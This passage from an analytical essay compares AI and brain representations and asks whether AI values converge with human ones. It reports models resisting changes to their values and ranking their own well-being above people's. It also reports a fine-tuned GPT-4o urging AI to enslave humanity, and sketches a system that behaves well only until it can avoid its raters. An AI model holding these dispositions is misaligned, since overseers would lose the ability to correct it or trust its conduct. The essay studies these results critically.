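The pictures differ too. Brain-Score's images for inferior temporal cortex show objects against unrelated backgrounds, so recognizing surfboards partly by the waves around them doesn't help a network match the brain. Everyday photographs of surfboards usually include waves, so the same network could match the brain well on those. This can't be the whole explanation, because Linsley and colleagues also found the decline with natural photographs.

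The disagreement may also be partly statistical, because brain scores can correlate positively with accuracy across a wide range of networks even if they decline among the most accurate ones. Suppose six networks classify 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of photographs correctly, and their brain scores are 20, 30, 40, 50, 48 and 46. The score falls after 70% accuracy, yet the correlation across all six networks is 0.88. Linsley and colleagues also drew their Brain-Score trend through the highest-scoring networks at each level of accuracy, while Shen and colleagues' correlation includes every network. But Shen and colleagues report that similarity kept rising near the top of the accuracy range, so the two results do conflict.

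Gokce and Schrimpf's plateau fits between them. They trained mainly on ImageNet and EcoSet, a collection of about 1.5 million photographs of things that matter to people. They did not train on the huge internet collections used for many of the most accurate networks, so their curves may end before the region where Linsley and colleagues find a decline.

There is good evidence that further scaling adds little to the match with monkey neurons, since two groups found this with different sets of networks. The evidence that the match declines is weaker, and the human scans suggest the opposite. To settle the question, someone would have to show the same pictures to people and monkeys and compare both sets of brain responses with the same networks.

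Elmoznino and Bonner found that networks whose activity varied in more directions across images predicted the brain better. These networks might score higher simply because they give the encoding model more material to fit. Yu and colleagues instead measured variation among closely related images, and found that networks with less of it matched the brain better. Both findings could hold if networks kept similar pictures tightly organized while spreading different kinds of pictures across many directions. In that case, a high score would reflect more than the amount of material available to fit.

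### Language models and listeners

In a typical language experiment, a person lies in a scanner and listens to a story. Researchers feed the transcript to a language model, a network trained to predict text, and fit an encoding model that predicts the person's brain activity from the network's activity.

Several studies find that bigger language models match brain activity better. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare 23 models with brain scans. Similarity rose with the amount of training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network). *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that brain scores rise with model size and the amount of preceding text the model can use. In models with higher scores,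 the order of the layers also corresponded more closely to the order of the brain's responses to a word.

Shen and colleagues found the strongest relationship of all. Across 36 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, similarity to the brain correlated at 0.89 with performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. But the people in the scanner saw only photographs, while the models read captions of them, so the result is a poor test of whether models process sentences as people do. It is more interesting as evidence of shared concepts, because the models grouped the scenes in partly the same way as people did, despite having only the captions.

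Two studies from 2026 found little benefit from size among larger models. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Going from about 7 billion to 13 or 14 billion parameters brought no systematic improvement.

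Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used scans of nine people who had listened to stories from a radio program. Models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse, especially in regions that process meaning. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average difference between the 3-billion and 14-billion models was 0.000, and both beat the 1.5-billion model by 0.073.

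The range of sizes explains part of the contrast with earlier work. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies published between 2023 and 2025. One of them, by Richard Antonello and colleagues, found that prediction improves with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters is one doubling, and noise could easily hide a small gain. Shen and colleagues' models span more than seven doublings, over which small gains would add up.

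But Oota and colleagues' results don't fit a steady gain per doubling well. Doubling from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters helped a lot, and the next two doublings brought no further gain. With nine participants, they could have missed a small improvement, but not one as large as the first. Their curve looks more like the plateau Gokce and Schrimpf found in vision, although it levels off at a much higher fraction of the ceiling.

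The benefit of more training data may level off early too. López-Cardona and colleagues describe an experiment in which models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear while growing up, came close to the best match with the brain. Training on billions of words improved the match only a little more.

These studies report very different numbers for what sounds like the same thing. Oota and colleagues report a score of 0.92 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used the same *Little Prince* recordings as Cui and colleagues. When they averaged over any large network of brain regions, they got correlations of at most 0.038, which corresponds to about 0.14% of the variation in the signal.

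Both results can be sound because the studies used different methods. Oota and colleagues divided their correlations by an estimate of how well other people's brain activity predicts a participant's, left out voxels that responded too unreliably, and picked each model's best layer. Yang and colleagues reported raw correlations and averaged over whole networks, including regions that respond little to stories. They also used different models and gave them only the current sentence as context. The 0.92 is therefore relative to a rather low ceiling, and is not the share of brain activity that a language model explains.

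### What the language scores reflect

Some of the match comes from simple properties of the text. Even untrained language models predict brain activity surprisingly well. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found that, on one dataset, these models explained no brain activity beyond what each sentence's length and position in the passage already explained.

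For trained models, most of the score came from these two facts plus static word embeddings. A static embedding assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings. It ignores context, so "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Word senses and sentence structure added only a little.

Feghhi and colleagues also warn about randomly assigning moments in a brain recording to fitting and testing. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighboring moments resemble each other whatever the person is hearing. With a random split, most test moments have close neighbors in the fitting data, which raises the score for reasons unrelated to language.

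Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each model on a complete ten-minute run that they had left out of the fitting. The match held in all three languages and in largely the same brain regions, which is good evidence that it is real. But static embeddings did as well as, or slightly better than, BERT, a language model that takes context into account. BERT's final layer did add information beyond its input in 46 of 416 brain regions, so context seems to matter, but only in some regions.

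They then tested two popular explanations for the match. One is prediction: perhaps both brains and models constantly guess the next word. The usual measure is surprisal, which is high when a word is unexpected:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log p(w \mid \text{context})$$

The other explanation is that both systems compress text into a small number of important dimensions. If either explanation accounted for the match, its measure should change from layer to layer along with the brain score. Surprisal fell steadily through BERT's 12 layers and dropped sharply at the last one, while the number of dimensions peaked at the tenth. The brain scores followed neither pattern.

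Yang and colleagues conclude that models and brains may both reflect the structure of language without performing the same computations. This counts against the simplest form of Cannell's explanation, that brains and networks match because both learn to predict their input, but it doesn't refute it. Surprisal is only one way to measure prediction, BERT is an old and small model, and the sentences in *The Little Prince* are simple, so context may make little difference.

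Yang and colleagues also found no orderly progression in which deeper layers match later stages of processing in the brain. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, because the two studies looked for different kinds of order. Yang and colleagues looked for an order across brain regions, using scans that blur several seconds of activity together. Such scans could miss an order in the milliseconds after a word.

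Some evidence suggests that simple confounds don't fully explain the match between language models and brains. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared 19 language models with brain scans of six people reading 243 sentences. The match disappeared for models with a similar design that had learned from proteins instead of text, so a suitable architecture alone doesn't produce it. Scores also dropped when Parra removed the signals that encode each word's position in the sentence. Parra interprets this drop as a sign that word order matters, but those signals also carry information about sentence length, one of the confounds Feghhi and colleagues identified.

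To check whether the large number of dimensions inflated the scores, Parra also reduced the brain scans from roughly 200,000 dimensions to 50, and the scores persisted. But Parra did not compress the models, so larger models might still score higher because their additional units give an encoding model more predictors. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Lin and colleagues that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. Once the researchers accounted for what the untrained models could already predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

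Cui and colleagues set to zero about 1% of the models' parameters, chosen because they were important in all three languages. In one model, perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, rose from 6.75 to nearly 3.8 million, and the model could no longer predict text. Across the models, the correlation with brain activity fell by 60%, which suggests that much of the match depends on what the models have learned about language. The remaining 40% may come from cruder properties of the text, since such badly damaged models presumably captured little else. Conversely, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models trained to predict brain activity poorly become worse at language.

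Oota and colleagues, however, found that language skill and brain score don't always rise and fall together. They compressed models by storing the parameters less precisely or deleting the smallest ones. Deleting half of the 3 billion parameters in one Qwen2.5 model lowered its brain score only from 0.92 to 0.91. Most compression methods left the brain score nearly unchanged, though compression often made the models worse at handling grammar and links between sentences. Conversely, the smallest models kept much of their language skill but had lower brain scores.

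Together, these studies suggest that language models and brains share a good deal of information about what words mean and somewhat less about how words combine. That makes a shared understanding of words like "hurt" and "help" more plausible.

### Regions tied to emotion and reward

Almost all of this evidence concerns recognizing things and understanding sentences. A few results, which are easy to overinterpret, come from parts of the brain that researchers associate with emotion and reward. Yang and colleagues found that, among regions beneath the cortex, language models best predicted activity in the caudate and putamen, which help the brain learn from reward, and in the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions. Shen and colleagues found a particularly close match between language models and limbic regions of the cortex, which also have a role in emotion.

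These regions do other things too, and Yang and colleagues connect their result to memory, the order of events and the use of context, all of which matter for following a story. The raw correlations below the cortex peaked at 0.035. Even a strong match would show only that a model contains information about what moves a listener, because a model could represent that a scene is frightening without having anything that works like fear.

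Neither study included the hypothalamus or the brainstem, where Byrnes locates the core of the human reward function. If Byrnes is right, the comparisons so far have left out the parts of the brain that most shape what people come to want.

### Differences that survive a high score

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers et al., 2022) lists about a dozen ways in which networks with high brain scores fail to see as people do. Some of these differences have since shrunk.

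**Texture and shape.** If a picture has the outline of a cat but the skin of an elephant, people call it a cat, while many older networks classified it as an elephant. By 2023, a 22-billion-parameter vision network from Google classified 87% of such pictures by shape, compared with 96% for people. But this test only measures whether shape or texture determines the answer when the two conflict. The maps that Linsley and colleagues collected show that, in ordinary photographs, accurate networks still rely on textures and backgrounds that people ignore.

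A network with a high brain score also doesn't necessarily group textures as people do. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 networks group 5,640 images of textures into the 47 categories that people use, such as "striped" and "bumpy". The best network recovered about half of the information in the human categories. The networks' performance did not correlate significantly with their Brain-Score results (the correlation was −0.13 for the overall vision score). With only 12 networks, a correlation had to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. All 12 networks were also older designs.

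**Degraded pictures.** Early networks failed on blurred, noisy or distorted photographs that people recognize easily. In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on very large datasets had closed much of this gap, and that their mistakes had become more like people's.

An attacker can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference but a network labels it a gibbon. Ordinary vision networks are still vulnerable to these adversarial images. Training on them reduces the vulnerability, and Linsley and colleagues report that training networks to use the same parts of a picture as people do makes their sensitivity to such changes more human-like.

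**Relations between parts.** Bowers and colleagues describe networks, built only to classify pictures, that ignore how the parts of an object fit together and cannot reliably judge whether two shapes are the same. The best systems of 2026, which combine images with language and reason in steps, solve much harder puzzles about relations, so these failures are no longer a general limit on what networks can do. But solving the puzzles doesn't show whether such systems represent relations as people do.

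In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues created images that produced nearly the same activity in a network's later layers as an ordinary photograph did. Many of these images looked like meaningless patterns to people. How recognizable a network's images were had little to do with how well that network predicted brain activity. This is a serious problem for the claim of similar representations, because a network that responds almost identically to a dog and a colorful smear groups images very differently from how people do, even if it scores well on ordinary photographs.

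The journal printed replies alongside Bowers and colleagues' paper. De Vries and colleagues expected most of the shortcomings to be "predominantly temporary in nature". Several others, including Linsley and Serre, pointed out that networks and people learn from different tasks, so changing the tasks might remove many differences. Later developments support both replies in part. With more training, networks had much less trouble with degraded pictures and shape. But as they grew more accurate, the parts of a picture they relied on became less like those people rely on, so better networks alone are evidently not enough to remove every difference.

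Golan and colleagues replied that no failure could refute neural networks as a class, because a large enough network can compute almost anything. They see networks as a language for stating theories about the brain. This is a reasonable defense of the research program, but it also means that a high score for one network is evidence about that network and not about neural networks in general, let alone future AI systems.

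Others thought the differences ran deeper. Moshe Gur argued that networks' units have almost nothing in common with neurons. Thomas Bever, Noam Chomsky and colleagues argued that language models lack the built-in categories that let a child learn a language from limited experience. In their example, a story mentions "the white rabbit" and then "the animal", and both people and ChatGPT took the two to be the same creature. When the sentences were reversed, people took them to be different creatures, but ChatGPT did not. One example from one early system is weak evidence about current models. Their point about experience is harder to dismiss, although the models came close to the best brain match after 100 million words, which suggests that the match doesn't require far more language than a child hears.

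The table sets out how strong the match is in each domain. "Scale" covers larger networks, more training data and higher accuracy.

| Domain | Degree of match | Trend with scale | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey visual cortex, looking at objects | About half of the possible score | Rises, then levels off; may fall among the most accurate networks | High that gains level off, moderate that they reverse |
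| Human visual cortex, looking at everyday scenes | Up to about 60% of the noise ceiling in some higher areas | Rises, with shrinking gains | Moderate |
| Which objects get confused | Partial | Still rising, but slowly | High within the tested range, low beyond it |
| Which parts of a picture matter | At best about half of the variation in human maps | Falls among the most accurate networks | Moderate, from one research group |
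| Grouping of textures | About half of the information in human categories | Not tested; no clear link to Brain-Score | Low, from 12 older networks |
| Listening to and reading language | Above 90% of the ceiling in some studies, but tiny raw correlations in others | Rises up to about 3 billion parameters, then little or no gain in recent studies | High that a match exists, low on its cause |
| Regions tied to emotion and reward | Weak, and open to other explanations | Unknown | Low |

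## Why do representations converge, and would values converge for the same reason?

Evolution built brains and engineers build neural networks, so even a partial match between their representations needs an explanation. That explanation affects whether we should expect values to converge too. If representations match because every capable system ends up with the same picture of reality, values would converge only if reality determines them too. If they match because people chose what the networks learn from, the networks might also learn some human values from that data.

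### One world, one picture of it

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks' representations are converging because the networks all learn about the same world. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it both carry information about the same scene. A network trained only on pictures and another trained only on text should therefore develop more similar representations as they improve. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

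Researchers have suggested three reasons why representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also work through an idealized case, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or at unrelated times. Apart from a constant, the best representation sets the similarity of observations $a$ and $b$ to

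$$\log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

where $P(a \mid b)$ is the chance of observing $a$ near $b$, and $P(a)$ is the chance of observing it at all. Suppose there is smoke at 1% of moments, but at 50% of moments near a fire. The ratio is 50 and its logarithm is about 3.9. A camera and a diary that both recorded every event completely would give the same figure, so networks trained on either would place smoke and fire equally close together. Real pictures and texts are less complete. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no image easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

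Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that the more capable ones resembled each other more. Yu and colleagues later found the same pattern, and the networks most similar to the best performer also predicted human brain activity better. Huh and colleagues also found that better language models matched vision networks more closely, although the score reached only 0.16 out of 1.

The natural abstractions hypothesis similarly holds that most minds end up using the same summaries of the world, but for a different reason. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2021 that such summaries exist because most details of a physical system don't affect things far away, and that they include people's everyday concepts.

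Wentworth and David Lorell later made this more exact. Suppose someone flips the same bent coin in two batches of a thousand. Once you know the coin's bias, seeing the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. You can also estimate the bias well from either batch alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a summary with both properties a natural latent. They proved that if two agents make the same predictions about what they observe, a natural latent in one agent's model is always a function of the hidden variables in the other's. This would be a strong guarantee for alignment researchers who want to find "harm" inside an AI system, but only if harm is also a natural latent, like the coin's bias.

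### What survives correction

Part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. With many units and few pictures, some units match by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

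To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, then repeated the whole comparison many times. Only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed a threshold $\tau$, which becomes the new zero:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

If the raw score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is only 0.17.

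Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision networks with language models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before correction and 0.45 after. A second measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both networks, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after correction. They conclude that networks converge on which things are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

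In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbors match closely. The earlier studies used 1,024 pictures, so the ten nearest neighbors were the closest 1% of the collection, and a car's neighbors might just be other vehicles. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. In a collection with millions of cars, a vision network might place a car near others photographed from the same angle, while a language model might place the car's caption near captions about the same make.

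The agreement on broad categories was real, because the overlap held steady when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the larger collection. But adding detail to the captions stopped helping at around 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing information was not the only obstacle. The upward trend also did not continue among recent language models when they were ranked by reasoning and knowledge tests.

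The amount of convergence also depends on the picture. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* that vision networks matched language models up to twice as well on pictures where the vision networks agreed with one another as on other pictures.

The similarity that survives may not always be in nearest neighbors. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 networks trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Networks that captured standard features of the signal better were more alike, but larger networks were not consistently more alike. The networks that captured these features better were also more similar to language models when measured by CKA, but not when measured by nearest neighbors. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse. The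 result rests on recordings from six people watching one television series, so it is a reason for caution more than a refutation.

Agreement on broad categories may not be enough for alignment, because many of the distinctions people care about most lie within a category, where representations of pictures and text agree least. For example, a white lie and a fraud are both deceptions, and a surgeon and an attacker both cut people.

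### Hard tasks and shared ways of life

According to contravariance theory, representations are similar because the task is difficult. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2024 that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that succeed are more likely to resemble each other. Yamins and Nayebi formalized this in theorems, including one about how similarity spreads through a network. If two networks without redundant parts match at their last layer, up to a linear mapping, then apart from rare exceptions they must also match at every earlier layer. Otherwise, an early difference would grow as it passed through the later layers and appear in the last one.

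Huh and colleagues consider systems that do different tasks in the same world, and Yamins and Nayebi expect much weaker similarity between such systems. Koepke and colleagues' results fit that expectation, since representations were far more similar between networks trained on the same kind of data than between a vision network and a language model.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) give a broader explanation in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on petals that are invisible to us, but cannot see red. On this view, a system's representations depend on its surroundings, senses, body, energy supply and goals. Two systems have similar representations where these constraints overlap, and a difference between them need not mean that either is wrong.

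Today's networks share many constraints with us. People took the photographs, wrote the text, named the categories and modeled the networks partly on the brain. Bosch and colleagues therefore suspect that researchers have sampled a small, human-centered group of systems and mistaken it for the full range. Huh and colleagues themselves list this bias among the possible causes of convergence.

The two views make different predictions about unfamiliar systems. Suppose engineers trained a very capable network on a bat's echoes and rewarded it for catching insects. If Huh and colleagues are right, its representations should become more like ours as it improves, at least to the extent that echoes contain the same information as sight. If Bosch and colleagues are right, it should settle on different representations that suit a bat. Nobody has tested a wide enough range of systems to decide between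 the two views. The evidence from pictures and text favors Bosch and colleagues on fine detail, but a shared world remains a good explanation for the broad categories.

### From shared facts to shared values

Huh and colleagues' formula contains only probabilities, so an arsonist and a firefighter who watched the same town would both get 3.9 for smoke and fire, though one hopes for fires and the other dreads them. Any capable learner can learn from the world that fire burns people and that burns hurt, but the world does not in the same way supply a reward function that makes those facts good or bad.

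Even if there are moral facts, and a complete picture of reality would include them, systems that discovered them would still have to care about them for their values to converge. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and the evidence for shared representations doesn't count against it.

The natural abstractions hypothesis is more promising here, because "what people value" could be a natural summary that would help any observer predict a great deal of human behavior. Wentworth considered this possibility in 2020 and recognized that even if a system learned human values as a concept, much as it learns temperature, training would still have to make them its goal.

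Contravariance theory also doesn't show that values would converge. The theorem about earlier layers allows any linear mapping at the last layer, including multiplication by −1, so it applies equally to networks with opposite preferences, such as the kind and cruel systems. If engineers trained a network to make the same choices as people in enough hard situations, the theory would give some reason to expect its internal processing to resemble theirs. But the shared values would come from the choices in the training data.

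Only the Umwelt hypothesis counts a system's goals among the causes of its representations. It implies that an AI system that never needs food, comfort or company should represent some things differently from us, so a close match between its representation of loneliness and ours, for example, would be modest evidence of a shared concern. But systems with opposed goals can need to make the same distinctions, as when a burglar and a night watchman both notice which windows have no lock. The hypothesis therefore predicts different representations when two systems care about different things, but not necessarily when they want opposite outcomes for the same thing.

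### The reply from human text

The case for convergence on human values is stronger for language models than for networks trained on photographs. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people constantly judge things as they describe them. Words like "betrayed", "generous" and "cruel" both describe and judge. A model that has to continue the sentence "She never forgave him, because" needs information about what people find hard to forgive. Such a model learns about human values, and because it learns by producing the kind of text people write, it may also come to express those values and act on them.

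*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the first half of this reply. It examined 14 models and found internal structure that matched human labels for moral language. The structure appeared during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, then reshaped some of it.

The second half is harder to establish because people also write threats, propaganda and fraudulent letters. Text therefore provides material for many different characters but does not determine which one a model will act as.

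It is also unclear what a moral representation refers to. Similarity scores could not distinguish networks that read a patch from those that recognized the object, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such measures cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. A pattern that is active for wrong acts might represent wrongness, whatever people condemn, or answers that human raters mark down. These coincide in most training data, so a system that cared only about how raters marked its answers would behave well until it could avoid the raters.

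*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tested models on a similar confusion. The models first saw choices in which a deeper value always accompanied a superficial preference, then choices that separated the two. Every model tended to follow the superficial preference, and larger models did so slightly more. Telling the models to follow the deeper value helped only somewhat.

### Do models' preferences converge, and on what?

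If text passes on values, models that learn from more of it might come to prefer the same things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. From the choices they estimated each outcome's average utility $\mu$, meaning how much the model favored it, and how much that utility varied, $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

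$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. More capable models had more consistent preferences, and their utilities were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping pretraining data.

Some of the rise in similarity could be a matter of noise. If two models' measured preferences have reliabilities $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ (the share of the variation that would repeat in a second test), then

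$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

Suppose the true correlation between two models' preferences is 0.8, whatever their size. The measured correlation would be 0.4 for two small models with reliabilities of 0.5, and 0.76 for two large models with reliabilities of 0.95. Since preferences become more consistent with scale, they could seem to converge even if their true similarity stayed the same. Averaging over repeated questions reduces this problem, but may not remove it.

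Even if the convergence is real, the models did not converge on what most people would want. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were reassuringly more averse to gaining power by coercion, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed.

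The exact exchange rates between outcomes deserve little weight. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model's overall ranking of 50 outcomes stays mostly stable during tasks such as writing a news article or a video script, but the exchange rates shift by large factors. Stated preferences may also have little influence on what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models did better work in support of outcomes they ranked highly, and found no increase in quality across 8,400 blind comparisons.

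Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models start on the tasks they chose. The models ranked ten types of question similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. For work in nine industries, the correlations were typically 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs hardly agreed. Models tended to agree with others of similar capability, so what models prefer seems to change with capability.

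The models favored questions from people in distress, which looks considerate, but they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found that three models from different companies all put exploration and personal growth ahead of kindness and connection when responding to everyday dilemmas. Many people would give the same advice, but few would want it to be the only advice available.

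Pretraining data cannot be the whole cause. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company tend to prioritize values alike, which suggests that the company's training choices matter as well as its data. *Value Drifts* (2025) shows that post-training can move a model from a neutral position on immigration to a firm one. Size does not always matter either, since *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no systematic link between size and endorsement of limits on human rights in three model families.

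The best explanation for the models' shared preferences, and the one Bosch and colleagues would give, is that the models were all trained on human text and then trained further in similar ways. Different training could therefore give a model different preferences, even if it understood the world equally well.

### When a little training changes a model's conduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were hostile or harmful, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, so the flaws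 alone did not cause it.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then produced the effect with a far smaller change. They kept all the original weights of a 14-billion-parameter model and trained a small addition to a single weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

The addition measures how strongly one pattern, $a$, is present in the incoming activity and adds another, $b$, to the output in proportion. This was enough to make the model give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, although it retained nearly everything it had learned.

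This counts against the hope that a model trained on text will reliably act on the human values it has absorbed. It also supports part of the reply from text. Training on bad code could hardly have led to bad medical advice or contempt for people unless the model already grouped different kinds of wrongdoing together, as people do. Researchers at OpenAI found that such training strengthened an internal pattern associated with villainous characters, and that a few hundred good examples could undo the damage. The model seems to have learned a fairly human distinction between good and bad conduct, along with the ability to behave either way.

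Knowledge and conduct are not completely separate. The added pattern changes activity in later layers, so some representations change too, and even the misaligned GPT-4o answered most questions normally.

### Knowing what is wrong without caring

People with psychopathy show little remorse or concern for others, yet share our world, our language and most of our biology. Studying them is a way to test whether someone can understand morality well without being moved by it.

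Early evidence suggested that people with psychopathy had a defective understanding of morality. In 1995, James Blair reported that offenders with psychopathy did not distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They tended to call both seriously wrong, but they may have done so to make a good impression. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told 109 offenders how many acts on a list most people considered morally wrong, so that calling everything wrong would no longer work. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest, although those who scored high on the emotional or antisocial parts of the assessment did somewhat worse.

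In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to a small group of offenders with psychopathy and found that the offenders' judgments were much like other people's. A 2018 review by Julia Marshall and colleagues combined many such studies. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual moral decisions and 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either.

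The comparison with AI is imperfect. Reporting what society condemns is easier than sincerely judging it wrong, and some philosophers deny that a person who is wholly unmoved has made a moral judgment. People with psychopathy also respond less strongly to other people's fear and distress, so some of their representations probably do differ from those of other people. But these differences are in how someone else's suffering affects them, and a test of whether they can tell right from wrong can largely miss that.

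## Do artificial networks learn from reward as brains do?

If people come to care about things through reward, as Steven Byrnes argues, how they learn from it matters too. Here AI and neuroscience have something more specific in common than partly matching representations. In the 1980s, computer scientists devised an equation for programs that learn by trial and error, and in the 1990s neuroscientists reported brain cells whose firing seemed to follow it.

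### An error that moves from the reward to the cue

Rewards often arrive some time after the events that made them possible, so a learner has to work out which earlier events predicted them. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced, does this by comparing each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the final result. As the learner moves from situation $s$ to the next situation $s'$, it computes an error:

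$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward that arrives with the new situation, $V$ is the learner's value function, and $\gamma$ is the weight it puts on the future. The error is the reward plus the discounted next value, minus the current value. This is a reward prediction error that can occur at any moment, including moments when there is no reward at all. The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error, called the learning rate:

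$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

On some evenings, at no fixed hour, the three-year-old hears her father's key in the door. He then lifts a bag onto the table and gives her a slice of mango, worth 1 unit of reward. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and all her values start at 0. She can't predict when the key will turn, so the value of the moment before it stays at 0.

| Evening | Error at the key | Error at the bag | Error at the mango | Value of the key afterwards | Value of the bag afterwards |
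|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first evening, only the mango produces an error, which raises the value of the bag to 0.5. On the second, the bag and the mango each produce an error of 0.5. Eventually the sound of the key produces the whole error and the mango produces none. If her father then brings home a bag without mango, the error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ when the slice fails to appear, and the values start to fall.

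### How dopamine came to look like this error

Psychologists already had reason to think that surprise drives learning. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then added a second cue to the first. The rats learned little about the second cue, although the outcome followed it just as reliably. Psychologists call this blocking, and the usual explanation is that an expected outcome leaves no prediction error to learn from.

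In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague connected the equation to dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release into many other regions. Most of the monkey dopamine neurons they described fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. They didn't respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Dudhabhate and Costa note in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) that 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons behaved this way, so even the original match was incomplete.

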